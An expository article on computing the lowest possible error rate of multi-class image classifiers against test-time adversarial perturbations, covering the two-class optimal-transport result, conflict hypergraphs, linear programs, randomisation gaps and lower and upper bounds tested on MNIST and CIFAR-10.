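# The optimal multi-class 0-1 loss under a test-time attacker: the method and findings of Dai, Ding, Bhagoji and coauthors

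## What the optimal loss is and how it was found for two classes

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as the digit shown in a scan of handwriting. In the early 2010s, researchers found that neural networks that classify ordinary images very accurately fail on images altered too slightly for a person to notice. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example, and someone who makes one after the network is trained is a test-time attacker. Researchers proposed many defences, but stronger attacks soon broke most of them. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered by a simulated attacker, held up best.

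An error rate under attack is hard to interpret by itself. If a defended network mislabels 40% of attacked images, the defence may be poor, or the attacker may be free to change the images so much that no classifier could do better. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification…*, showed how to calculate the lowest error rate any classifier could reach on a given dataset against a given attacker. Three of the seven authors, Arjun Nitin Bhagoji, Daniel Cullina and Prateek Mittal, had already solved the problem for two classes, where the idea is easier to understand.

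### The game between attacker and classifier

The problem is a game between an attacker and a classifier. A labelled example (x, y) is drawn from a distribution P, where x is the input and y its true label. The attacker sees both and picks any point x̃ from the neighbourhood N(x), the set of inputs allowed as substitutes for x. This set always contains x, so the attacker may leave the input unchanged. The classifier receives only x̃ and must predict y. The theory allows other neighbourhoods, but in most of the experiments N(x) is a ball containing every point within Euclidean (ℓ2) distance ε of x, where ε is the attacker's budget.

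The 0-1 loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is the error rate. A hard classifier always gives the same label for the same input. A soft classifier h gives each label a probability, and can be treated as choosing a label at random with those probabilities. Its loss on an input x with true label y is the chance of a wrong answer, 1 − h(x)_y, where h(x)_y is the probability it gives to y. For a hard classifier, this equals the ordinary 0-1 loss.

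The robust loss of a classifier is its expected loss when the attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. The optimal loss L* is the infimum of the robust loss over all classifiers, that is, the greatest value that none of them can get below:

L* = inf over h of E [ sup over x̃ in N(x) of (1 − h(x̃)_y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

The order of the two operations matters because the classifier is chosen first and the attacker then responds, knowing h completely and having unlimited time to search. The attacker can predict everything except the outcome of a soft classifier's random draw.

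L* is the infimum of the loss over every possible function from inputs to label probabilities. Any neural network design can represent only some of those functions, so adding layers or improving the training method cannot reduce the loss below L* while the data and neighbourhoods stay the same. For any finite dataset, some classifier has loss L*, but a network of practical size may be unable to represent it, and training may fail to find it.

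In the experiments, P is a list of training images, each with equal probability. With a budget of zero, L* is 0 unless the same image appears under two labels, because a lookup table would classify every image correctly. The optimal loss rises above 0 only when neighbourhoods of differently labelled examples overlap. It therefore depends on how close the classes are relative to the budget, and hardly at all on whether the images are hard to recognise.

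Dai and colleagues want to know the optimal loss, L*, so that practitioners can "measure progress for defenses and step away from the attack-defense arms race". Bhagoji, in *Research Statement*, likewise describes such limits as a benchmark for people who train robust models. Without one, a defence looks good until somebody breaks it, and nobody can tell how much further it could improve. L* also helps in choosing the attacker's budget, because if L* is close to the error rate of guessing, a bad result can't be used to judge the training method.

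### Two classes: conflicting pairs and transport cost

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, studied two equally likely classes. If the neighbourhoods of two examples from different classes share a point x̃, the attacker can turn either example into x̃, so a hard classifier is wrong for one of them whichever label it gives x̃. For Euclidean balls of radius ε, two such examples conflict when they are at most 2ε apart, since the attacker can then move both to the midpoint. Each conflicting pair forces at least one error, so a set of pairs with no examples in common forces at least as many errors as there are pairs.

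To find the largest total that such pairs can force, the 2019 paper turned to optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution of mass onto another as cheaply as possible. Each class carries a total mass of 1, spread over its examples. Moving mass from an example of the first class to an example of the second costs 0 per unit if the two conflict and 1 if they do not. Write C for the cost of the cheapest plan. The main theorem is

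C = 1 − 2L*.

When no examples conflict, C is 1 and the optimal loss is 0. When the attacker can pair off the two classes completely, C is 0 and the optimal loss is 1/2, no better than tossing a coin. The theorem covers continuous distributions as well as finite lists, under mild technical conditions on the neighbourhoods, and establishes that some classifier attains L*.

For finite data, the calculation becomes a graph problem. Each example is a dot, and a line joins every conflicting pair. All lines run from one class to the other, so the graph has two sides. A matching is a set of lines in which no two share a dot. With n examples per class and a largest matching of M lines, the optimal transport plan moves M of the n portions of mass without adding to C, so C = 1 − M/n and L* = M/(2n). By the König–Egerváry theorem, the smallest set of dots that touches every line in a two-sided graph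 also has M members. The best classifier achieves this loss by giving up on those M examples and labeling the rest correctly, which is possible because no two of the remaining examples conflict.

A case with two points per class can be checked by hand. Class A has points at 0 and −5 on a line, class B has points at 1 and 6, and each point carries half of its class's mass. With a budget of 0.6, two examples conflict if they lie within 1.2 of each other, so the only conflicting pair is A's point at 0 and B's point at 1. The optimal transport plan moves the mass at 0 to 1 at zero cost and the mass at −5 to 6 at a cost of 1/2, so C = 1/2 and L* = 1/4.

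A classifier that answers A below −3 and B everywhere else attains the optimal loss of 1/4. It gets three of the four examples right whatever the attacker does, and misclassifies only the A at 0. Randomising does not lower this loss. If a soft classifier answers A with probability t at the shared point 0.5, its expected loss on the two conflicting examples is at least (1 − t)/4 + t/4, which is 1/4 for every t. With two classes, some hard classifier always attains the optimal loss.

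If B's second point moves from 6 to −1, it also conflicts with the A at 0. That makes two conflicts, but they share a dot, so the largest matching still has one line. The same classifier still loses only one example, and L* stays at 1/4. A graph with many lines can therefore have a low optimal loss if most of them meet at a few examples.

The 2019 paper also solved exactly the case of two Gaussian (bell-shaped) classes with the same spread and with centres at μ and −μ, for which a linear classifier is optimal. If each class has unit variance in every direction and the attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, the optimal loss is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds ‖μ‖ − ε. For ‖μ‖ = 2, this is about 2% without an attacker, 16% at a budget of 1 and 50% at a budget of 2. The same classifier is best at every budget in this case, but not if the attacker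 may instead shift every coordinate by up to ε (an ℓ∞ budget). The attacker can then make a coordinate useless for telling the classes apart if their centres are close enough in that coordinate. The best classifier therefore depends on the budget, and improving accuracy under attack can lower accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### How trained two-class networks compared

In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues applied the theorem to three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Each has ten classes, of which they used only those numbered 3 and 7, with 2,000 training images per class. They measured the distance between every image in one class and every image in the other, marked the pairs within 2ε, and ran an off-the-shelf matching routine.

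For comparison, they adversarially trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a larger one, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Without an attacker, these networks were right 99.9% and 97% of the time. The attack was projected gradient descent, which changes an image in small steps that raise the network's loss and moves it back into the ball if it leaves. This attack can miss the worst alteration, so the measurements can underestimate both the true robust loss and its distance from the optimum.

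There was a gap even at budgets where training worked. Training stopped converging beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. It is odd that training failed at the smallest budget on CIFAR-10, because the two classes are better separated there. The attacker needs a much larger budget than on the other two datasets to raise the optimal loss to that of random guessing. The 2019 paper attributed the failures to a large share of the data lying close to the decision boundary once the attacker has moved it. That explanation is plausible for MNIST but harder to accept for CIFAR-10, where the group later calculated that the optimal loss is zero up to a budget of about 4.

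Under an ℓ∞ limit, the minimum loss was almost always 0 for budgets below 0.5. At 0.5, the attacker could change any two images into the same image, and the minimum loss jumped to 1/2. A minimum of 0 helps little in ranking defences, but it means that every error a network makes on those images is avoidable.

The training loss was one possible explanation of the gap. The 0-1 loss has no useful slope for training to follow, so networks usually minimise a smooth substitute, the cross-entropy, which on each example is −log of the probability given to the true label. Bhagoji, Cullina, Vikash Sehwag and Mittal also derived the lower bound on this loss in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021).

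Their derivation starts from q_v, the probability that the classifier is right on example v after the worst alteration. If u and v conflict, then q_u + q_v ≤ 1, because at the shared input the probabilities of the two labels sum to 1. The paper proved that every set of values satisfying these inequalities and 0 ≤ q_v ≤ 1 can be achieved by some classifier. Minimising the average of −log q_v under these constraints therefore gives the cross-entropy floor, and minimising the average of 1 − q_v gives L* again.

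A general-purpose solver took 13 hours to solve the complete two-class CIFAR-10 problem, according to the conference poster by Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021). Their algorithm starts by setting each probability q_v to the share of v's class in the data. It then solves a maximum-flow problem, which either confirms that these values are optimal or splits the examples into those whose probability should be higher and those whose probability should be lower. If the examples are split, the algorithm repeats the procedure on each part. It was up to 3,000 times faster than the general-purpose solver and took tens of seconds on the benchmark datasets.

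With 5,000 training images per class, the floor rose above zero only past a budget of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.0 on CIFAR-10. The 2021 team then trained ResNet-18 networks and attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On the Fashion-MNIST training images the cross-entropy losses were as follows (a coin-tosser scores 0.693):

| Budget | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with soft labels | Optimal |
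|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.349 | 0.326 | 0.305 |
| 5.0 | 0.451 | 0.419 | 0.401 |

The soft labels are the optimal classifier's probabilities, with a minimum set for the true class, and training on them closed about half the gap or more. The gap was far larger for the 0-1 loss. Using cross-entropy as a substitute for the 0-1 loss therefore explains part of the problem, but not all of it, because some gap remains in the cross-entropy itself.

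Differences this small deserve some caution. The appendix lists a larger network, ResNet-50, with a loss of 0.387 at budget 5.0, which is below the reported lower bound of 0.401. No classifier can have a true loss below that bound on the same data, so either AutoAttack missed some damaging alterations or the two figures come from different samples.

On CIFAR-10 the floor was 0 at budgets of 1.0 and 2.0. At 1.0 the training loss also fell to 0, but accuracy under attack on new test images was just above 50%. At 2.0 it was below 50%. Bhagoji and colleagues consider both results very far from optimal. At the smaller budget, though, the network had reached the floor on the training images and failed only to generalise to new ones. The researchers acknowledge that the floor is valid only for the images used to calculate it. It rises as more images are included, and in tests on artificial Gaussian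 data the floor for a sample was lower than the floor for the underlying distribution, with a larger gap in higher dimensions.

### Why two classes are not enough

Both earlier papers listed the extension to many classes as future work, and the 2021 poster sketched it. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2022) presented a first version, *Lower Bounds on 0-1 Loss for Multi-Class Classification…*, at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The preprint of the full paper followed in February 2023, and Dai and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS that December as a spotlight, a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers. Sihui Dai of Princeton and Wenxin Ding of the University of Chicago are equal first authors. Bhagoji and Cullina, who shared first authorship of both two-class papers, are also coauthors.

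With three or more classes, a single altered input can lie within reach of several classes at once. Suppose a 3, a 7 and a 9 all conflict pairwise. The attacker may have one image that could have come from any of the three, in which case the classifier has to divide its probability among three labels at that point. Or the attacker may have only three separate images, each of which could have come from two of the digits, so the classifier never has to choose between more than two labels. The conflicting pairs are the same in both cases, but the optimal loss can differ. The graph also no longer has two sides, so the matching theorem does not apply. Dai and colleagues therefore replaced the graph with a conflict hypergraph, which records larger groups of conflicting examples as well as pairs.

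## Computing the optimal loss exactly for several classes

The calculation has three steps: representing each example as a vertex, finding the groups of examples that the attacker can turn into the same input, and solving a linear program. The running example has three equally likely points, u, v and w, each from a different class. They form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and the attacker can move each point a Euclidean distance of up to ε.

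### Building the conflict hypergraph

In the hypergraph of Dai and colleagues, every example with positive probability is a vertex, as in the two-class graph. A set of vertices is a hyperedge if its members all have different labels and their neighbourhoods have a point in common. With K classes, a hyperedge therefore has at most K members. A single example counts as a hyperedge, and so does every subset of a hyperedge, because an input within reach of three examples is also within reach of any two of them. The search therefore needs to test a triple only if all three of its pairs are edges.

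For a Euclidean attacker, an input x̃ lies in the neighbourhoods of several examples exactly when a ball of radius ε around x̃ contains them all. So the examples form a hyperedge if the smallest ball that encloses them has a radius of at most ε. For two examples, this radius is half the distance between them, so they conflict when they are at most 2ε apart, as in the two-class case.

For larger sets, Dai and colleagues start from the circumsphere, the sphere that passes through all the examples and has its centre in the flat space they span. Its radius depends only on the distances between examples, so nobody has to set up coordinates in a space with thousands of pixels. Let D be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the squared distance between examples i and j, and let **1** be a column of ones. If D has an inverse, the circumradius is

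r = 1 / √(2 · **1**ᵀD⁻¹**1**),

where **1**ᵀD⁻¹**1** is simply the sum of all the entries of D⁻¹.

This follows from writing the centre as a weighted average of the examples, with weights α that sum to 1. The centre must be equally far from every example, which reduces to Dα = c**1** for some constant c. Since the weights sum to 1, c = 1/(**1**ᵀD⁻¹**1**), and the squared radius is c/2.

In the triangle, D has 0 on the diagonal and 4 everywhere else. Each row of D⁻¹ sums to 1/8, so the entries total 3/8 and r = 1/√(3/4), or about 1.155. Each pair of points becomes an edge at a budget of 1, when the attacker can move both to their midpoint. The three points become a triple only at 1.155, when the attacker can move them all to the centre of the triangle, so budgets from 1 up to 1.155 give three edges but no triple.

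The circumsphere is the smallest enclosing ball only if none of the weights in α is negative. In an obtuse triangle, one weight is negative. For example, if two sides of length 2 meet at an angle of 120°, the weights are 1, 1 and −1, and the circumradius is 2. But a ball centred on the middle of the longest side encloses all three points with a radius of only 1.73. At a budget of ε = 1.8, comparing the circumradius with ε would therefore miss this hyperedge. To avoid this, Dai and colleagues discard the points with negative weights and use the circumsphere of the others. In an obtuse triangle, this correctly leaves the two ends of the longest side. With four or more examples, the remaining points may need the same check again.

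### The linear program

Let p_v be the probability of example v in the data and q_v, as in the two-class case, the probability that the classifier is right on v under attack. The classifier's accuracy under attack is the sum of p_v q_v over all examples, written pᵀq. The program is

maximise pᵀq subject to q ≥ 0 and Bq ≤ **1**.

The matrix B has a row for each hyperedge and a column for each example, with a 1 where the example belongs to the hyperedge and a 0 elsewhere. Each row of Bq ≤ **1** therefore requires the values of q for the examples in one hyperedge to sum to at most 1. The optimal loss L* is 1 minus the maximum.

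In the middle range of budgets, the binding constraints on the triangle are q_u + q_v ≤ 1, q_u + q_w ≤ 1 and q_v + q_w ≤ 1. Adding them gives 2(q_u + q_v + q_w) ≤ 3, so the three values total at most 3/2 and the accuracy is at most 1/2. Setting every q to 1/2 reaches this limit. Once the triple is a hyperedge, its constraint q_u + q_v + q_w ≤ 1 makes the pair constraints redundant, and accuracy is at most 1/3.

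| Budget ε | Largest hyperedges | An optimal q | Optimal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | single points | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| from 1 to about 1.155 | three edges | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 |
| about 1.155 and above | the triple | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2/3 |

Changing the probabilities of the examples doesn't change the hypergraph, but it can change the solution. Suppose the three points have unequal probabilities. If only the pairs conflict, the best accuracy is the largest of p_u, p_v, p_w and 1/2. If the triple is also a hyperedge, the best accuracy is the largest of the three probabilities. The triple therefore raises the loss only when every point has a probability below 1/2. Dai and colleagues print these two expressions as L*, but under their own program they equal 1 − L*. When the triple is a hyperedge and the points are equally likely, the printed version gives an optimal loss of 1/3,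 but a classifier can do no better than guess among three labels, for a loss of 2/3.

### Why the program gives the optimal loss

The proof must show that every classifier satisfies the constraints and that, for every q satisfying them, some classifier does at least as well.

The first half extends the two-class argument from pairs to hyperedges. The attacker can turn every member of a hyperedge into the same input x̃. The members all have different labels, so the probabilities the classifier gives those labels at x̃ sum to at most 1. Each member's q is at most the probability of its label at x̃, so the values of q in the hyperedge also sum to at most 1.

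For the other half, we build a classifier from any q that satisfies the constraints. At an input x̃, it gives each label a probability equal to the largest q among the examples of that class that the attacker could have turned into x̃, or 0 if there are none. The examples with these largest values have different labels and all have x̃ in their neighbourhoods, so they form a hyperedge and their values sum to at most 1. Any leftover probability can go to any label. Wherever the attacker moves v, the classifier gives the label of v probability at least q_v.

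Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, give a simpler version of this proof that covers hard and soft classifiers together. As with two classes, the same constraints also give the lower bound for cross-entropy and for any other loss that falls when the true label receives more probability.

In the middle range of the triangle, this construction gives the labels of u and v probability 1/2 each at any input within reach of both. At an input within reach of u alone, it gives u's label 1/2, and the remaining 1/2 can go to u's label too. Each unaltered point is within reach of only itself, because the others are 2 away. The resulting classifier therefore makes no errors without an attacker, but it is wrong half the time with one.

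### The attacker's best strategy

Every linear program has a companion, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual is

minimise **1**ᵀz subject to z ≥ 0 and Bᵀz ≥ p.

The dual linear program gives each hyperedge e a weight z_e, so that the hyperedges containing each example v have a total weight of at least p_v. It minimizes the total weight of all the hyperedges. For any feasible z, this total is an upper bound on every classifier's accuracy, because pᵀq ≤ zᵀBq ≤ **1**ᵀz. If a feasible q and z satisfy pᵀq = **1**ᵀz, both are therefore optimal.

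A cover also defines a randomised attack. For each hyperedge e, the attacker picks one input x̃(e) that every example in e can reach. Given an example v, the attacker chooses among the hyperedges that contain v, picking e with probability at most z_e/p_v, and turns v into x̃(e). The cover is large enough for these probabilities to add up to 1. At x̃(e), each label accounts for at most z_e of the total probability, so the classifier gains at most z_e in accuracy whichever label it chooses. Over all hyperedges, it gains at most **1**ᵀz.

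In the middle range of the triangle, the optimal cover assigns a weight of 1/6 to each edge. Each point lies on two edges, whose weights add up to its probability of 1/3. The attacker moves each point to the midpoint of one of its two edges, chosen with equal probability. Two labels are then equally likely at each midpoint, so the classifier is right at most half of the time. When all three points are within reach of the centre, the optimal cover assigns a weight of 1/3 to the triple, and the attacker always moves the point to the centre.

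With unequal probabilities, the optimal cover may give some examples more weight than they need. Suppose u, v and w have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each pair conflicts but the three together do not. An optimal cover puts weight 0.4 on the edge between u and v and 0.2 on the edge between u and w, for a total of 0.6. This gives v and w more weight than their probabilities require. By a general property of linear programs, q is 0 for such examples in every optimal solution. The best classifier therefore always answers with u's label, while the attacker changes every v and w into an input that could have come from u.

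García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, reached the multi-class problem independently, through optimal transport. They treat each class as mass spread over the inputs, and the attacker may move this mass within the budget. Against a given attack, the best classifier answers at each input with the class that has the most mass there, so its accuracy is the sum of these largest masses. The attacker tries to reduce this sum by moving mass from different classes to the same inputs, and the smallest sum it can reach is 1 − L*. The transport problem is called "multimarginal" because it involves one distribution per class, whereas the two-class theorem needed only two distributions.

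For finite data, the attacker's transport problem amounts to the covering problem above. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) describes the transport problem using "valid interactions", which are the same sets as the hyperedges. The transport theory is more general because it also covers continuous distributions and other ways of limiting the attacker. The hypergraph version is easier to work through by hand, and a standard solver can compute its exact value when the hypergraph is small enough.

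### Hard classifiers and the value of randomising

Both groups found the three-point example. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim worked through it case by case and showed that in the middle range, with balanced probabilities, no hard classifier can be part of an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

A hard classifier is either right or wrong on each example after the worst alteration, so every q_v is 0 or 1. The pair constraints then allow it to be right on at most one end of each edge, so the examples it gets right form an independent set. Larger hyperedges add no further constraints, because all their pairs are already edges. Conversely, the construction in the proof turns any independent set into a hard classifier that is right on all of it. The best hard classifier is therefore right on the independent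 set with the largest total probability.

In the middle range of the triangle, every pair is an edge, so an independent set has only one member. The best hard classifier is right on one point in three and has a loss of 2/3, while the best soft classifier has a loss of 1/2. The soft classifier does better because the attacker must choose a midpoint before the classifier draws its label at random. Only two labels are possible at any midpoint, and the classifier can split its probability between them.

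With two classes this never happens if every function is available as a classifier. The region of permitted q then has corners only at points where every coordinate is 0 or 1, and a linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner. The triangle's region has an extra corner at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved the two-class result for probabilistic classifiers in general. They turn a probabilistic classifier into a deterministic one that picks the first class whenever its probability is above a chosen threshold. The probabilistic classifier's loss is the average of the deterministic losses over all thresholds between 0 and 1, so at least one threshold does no worse. With three classes, a single threshold no longer determines the answer.

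Their result does not rule out randomised defences for two classes in practice, where the defender chooses from a limited family of networks. Picking at random from several networks can then beat using any one of them, if at some input the attacker can fool any single network but cannot fool them all with the same alteration. The advantage of randomising also depends on measuring average error. If an attacker can submit the same midpoint ten times and needs only one mistake, a classifier that tosses a coin will almost certainly make one.

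The best hard classifier is also harder to compute. The soft optimum is the solution of a linear program, which can be found efficiently, but the hard optimum requires an independent set of maximum weight, which is NP-hard to find and, on general graphs, NP-hard even to approximate well. The geometry of the data does not generally make the problem easier, because any graph is the conflict graph of some dataset with enough dimensions and classes. With several classes, the soft optimum is both lower and easier to compute, at least until there are too many hyperedges.

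### When randomising can help

The three-point example relies on symmetry, which left open how common such cases are. In 2025, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues studied the randomisation gap, the loss of the best hard classifier minus that of the best soft one. They proved that for a given set of labelled points, some choice of probabilities makes the gap positive if and only if the conflicts have at least one of these features:

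- Some set of examples conflicts pairwise but is not a hyperedge, as in the middle range of the triangle.
- The graph of edges contains an odd hole or an odd anti-hole. An odd hole is a ring of five, seven or any larger odd number of examples in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours. An odd anti-hole is the same pattern with conflicts and non-conflicts swapped.

A ring of five equally likely points is the smallest odd hole. A hard classifier can classify at most two of the five correctly, so its lowest loss is 3/5. A soft classifier can classify each point correctly with probability 1/2, for a loss of 1/2, which is 1/10 lower.

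Neither feature guarantees a gap for a particular dataset. In the triangle with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, always answering with u's label is optimal even among soft classifiers, so the gap is 0. An efficient algorithm can check whether either feature is present. Deciding whether the gap reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general method is very unlikely to exist.

The gap between the best hard and soft classifiers can be large when there are many classes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues take K equally likely points, each of its own class, where the i-th point has a 1 in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere. All pairs are √2 apart, so at a budget of 1/√2, about 0.707, every pair is an edge. No three points share an altered input until the budget reaches about 0.816. A hard classifier can be right on only one point, so its accuracy is 1/K. A soft classifier can set every q to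 1/2, so the gap is at least 1/2 − 1/K. With ten classes, the best hard classifier has a loss of 90% and the best soft classifier has a loss of 50%.

This dataset is hardly realistic because it has only one example per class. The 2025 paper therefore also builds datasets from triangle-free graphs. These datasets have many more examples than classes, and their gap can be made arbitrarily close to 1/2. The gap comes entirely from odd holes.

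The triangle-free construction also works against an ℓ∞ attacker, but the K-point example does not. An ℓ∞ neighbourhood is a box with sides parallel to the axes. If every two boxes in a set overlap, then in each coordinate their intervals all share a value, and these values give a point in every box. Every set of examples that conflict pairwise is therefore a hyperedge, and only odd holes and anti-holes can produce a gap. For three points at an ℓ∞ distance of 2 from one another, the optimal loss jumps from 0 to 2/3 at a budget of 1, with no middle range of budgets. The hyperedge test is also simpler, since checking the pairs is enough and no enclosing ball has to be computed.

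## Bounding the optimal loss when the exact calculation is too large

The linear program needs a constraint for every hyperedge. A hyperedge contains at most one example from each class, so a class of n examples offers n + 1 choices (one of its examples, or none), and multiplying these counts across classes gives the number of possible hyperedges. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 training images each, which makes 5,001¹⁰, or about 10³⁷, possible sets. At a small budget very few of these are real hyperedges, but the exact calculation still requires finding them, and their number rises steeply as the budget grows.

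Dai and colleagues therefore solved the exact program only for problems with three classes. For ten classes, they used two lower bounds and one upper bound on the optimal loss.

### Truncation

The most direct way to reduce the computation is to keep only hyperedges of at most m examples and solve the same program. Removing constraints on q cannot lower the maximum accuracy, so the resulting loss, L*(m), is a lower bound on L*. L*(m) never decreases as m grows. It starts at L*(1) = 0, because a single example conflicts with nothing, and reaches L* at m = K, where K is the number of classes. At m = 2, only conflicting pairs remain, so there is no need to compute enclosing balls for larger sets.

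L*(m) is also the exact optimal loss of a game that is easier for the classifier. In this game, the attacker sees the example, then gives the classifier the altered input and a list of m labels that must include the true one. In the triangle of three equally likely points, the optimal loss is 2/3 when all three conflict together. With m = 2, the list rules out one label, so the classifier guesses between the other two and L*(2) is 1/2.

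García Trillos and colleagues proved a limit on how much truncation can lose. Take an optimal cover for the full problem, that is, the hyperedge weights that describe the attacker's best strategy. Let Z_k be the total weight on hyperedges of exactly k examples. Then

L* − L*(m) ≤ sum over k > m of (k/m − 1) Z_k.

The proof replaces each large hyperedge with smaller ones. If a hyperedge of k examples has weight z, the proof spreads that weight evenly over the hyperedge's subsets of m examples, scaled so that every example keeps the coverage it had. Each subset covers m examples instead of k, so the total weight rises from z to (k/m)z. The resulting cover uses only small hyperedges, and its total weight is an upper limit on accuracy in the truncated program.

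For the three points, the optimal cover puts weight 1/3 on the triple. The guarantee at m = 2 is therefore (3/2 − 1) × 1/3 = 1/6, which equals the difference between 2/3 and 1/2.

Evaluating the guarantee requires the weights Z_k, which come from solving the full problem. The guarantee still helps show when truncation is safe. If the best attack merges a share s of the data in groups larger than m, the error is at most s(1/m − 1/K). For example, with ten classes and m = 2, if the attack merges 5% of the data in groups larger than two, the error is at most two percentage points.

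Truncation also keeps L*(m) from exceeding 1 − 1/m, because setting every q to 1/m satisfies all the remaining constraints. L*(2) is therefore at most 1/2 however strong the attacker is. It stops being informative when it gets close to 1/2, because the true loss can reach 9/10 on ten balanced classes.

### Combining two-class results

Two-class problems have their own fast algorithm, and ten classes make only 45 pairs. Let a_ij be the optimal loss when the data contain only classes i and j. Dai and colleagues combine these losses through another game in which the attacker chooses a list of two labels. This time the attacker sees only the class before choosing the list, and the example is drawn afterwards.

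Let s_ij be the probability that the attacker names the pair i and j when the true class is i. The probabilities for each class sum to 1, and s_ij must equal s_ji, so that the list gives the classifier no hint about which of the two labels is right. The attacker may also give up on a class, which contributes no loss. The bound is the largest possible value of

sum over i and j of P(i) a_ij s_ij,

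where P(i) is the probability of class i. When the classes are equally likely, this is a maximum-weight coupling: it pairs off the classes, in fractions if necessary, so that the total loss of the pairs is as large as possible.

A dataset of four equally likely points shows how much this can miss. Class A contains a1 and a2, class B contains b, and class C contains c. The only conflicts are between a1 and b and between a2 and c. Each conflict forces the classifier to make one error, so the true loss is 1/2.

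The two-class problem of A against B has three equally likely points and one conflict, so its loss is 1/3. The loss for A against C is also 1/3, and for B against C it is 0. Classes A and B together hold 3/4 of the data, so an attacker who always pairs A with B causes a loss of 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. Dividing A between B and C also gives 1/4, because s_AB and s_AC sum to at most 1. The bound is therefore 1/4, half the true loss of 1/2. It is lower because the attacker in this game must choose which class to pair with A before knowing which of A's points will be drawn, while a real attacker can move a1 towards b and a2 towards c.

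Real data show the same pattern. On MNIST at a budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found much higher losses for 4 against 9 and 7 against 9 than for any other pair. Both pairs include the 9s, so the coupling cannot count both in full. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, the hardest pair was birds and deer, and frogs were also hard to separate from either. There is reason to doubt the pairwise bound whenever one class appears in several high-loss pairs, as here.

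### An upper bound from a random ordering

We cannot tell from a lower bound alone how far it is below the optimum. Dai and colleagues again use independent sets to get an upper bound, since L* is at most 1 minus the probability of any such set. The most probable independent set is too hard to find, but the Caro–Wei theorem from graph theory guarantees that one of a certain size exists.

Their version allows weights. Give each example v a weight w_v of at least 0. Then some independent set has a total probability of at least

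sum over v with w_v > 0 of p_v w_v / (w_v + the weights of all examples that conflict with v).

To see why, suppose we repeatedly draw examples at random, each with probability proportional to its weight, and keep v if it appears before every example it conflicts with. Two conflicting examples cannot both come first, so the kept examples form an independent set. The chance of keeping v is the fraction in the formula, so the sum is the average probability of the kept set. At least one possible kept set must have a probability at least as large as this average.

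In the four-point dataset, every point has exactly one conflict. With equal weights, each point survives with probability 1/2, so the upper bound is 1/2. The edges alone give a lower bound of L*(2) = 1/2, so the optimal loss is exactly 1/2. The pairwise bound would have left a range from 1/4 to 1/2.

The number of examples the procedure keeps depends on the weights. Suppose one central example conflicts with ten others that do not conflict with each other. With equal weights, the procedure keeps about five of the eleven on average, although a classifier can classify ten correctly. If the central example has weight 0, the procedure keeps all ten others. Dai and colleagues take their weights from the solution for L*(2), where an example like the central one gets a q of 0.

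The upper bound uses only pairs and applies to hard classifiers, so it can be too high even with good weights. For the triangle, it is 2/3 and L*(2) is 1/2, whether or not all three points conflict at once. A gap between the two bounds may therefore come from a missing hyperedge, the advantage of randomising, or a poor choice of weights.

### Results on ten classes

Dai and colleagues computed these bounds for the full training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 under a Euclidean attacker. At small budgets, L*(2), L*(3) and L*(4) were almost the same, and the Caro–Wei bound was just above them. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, including about 3 million three-way hyperedges and 10 million four-way ones did not change the lower bound. At a budget of 4, hyperedges outnumbered edges by about 100 to 1 but still had no noticeable effect. At the budgets the team could test on CIFAR-100, larger hyperedges made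 no difference either.

The agreement ended at larger budgets. In the three-class problems, L*(3), which is exact there, rose above L*(2) only once the loss passed about 0.4. The Caro–Wei bound began to climb sharply at a budget of 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, leaving a wide range of possible values for the optimal loss. The pairwise bound was much looser than the bounds from truncation.

The running times for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4 were as follows:

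| Bound | Type | Time |
|---|---|---|
| L*(2) | lower | 188 seconds |
| L*(3) | lower | 10,414 seconds (2.9 hours) |
| L*(4) | lower | unfinished after a day |
| Pairwise combination | lower | 328 seconds |
| Caro–Wei | upper | 192 seconds |

The Caro–Wei time is only four seconds longer than that for L*(2), presumably because it includes solving L*(2) for the weights. The pairwise time is for 45 problems run one after another, and running them in parallel would shorten it. The pairwise bound was slower to compute and looser than L*(2) at this budget, but the team could still compute it at budgets where the truncated programs had become too large.

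### Why millions of hyperedges changed so little

A program with only edge constraints always has an optimal solution in which every q is 0, 1/2 or 1. All pairs within a hyperedge conflict, so if one member has a q of 1, the others must have 0. A hyperedge can therefore rule out such a solution only if at least three of its members have a q of 1/2. If no hyperedge has three such members, adding the hyperedge constraints does not change the optimal loss, however many hyperedges there are.

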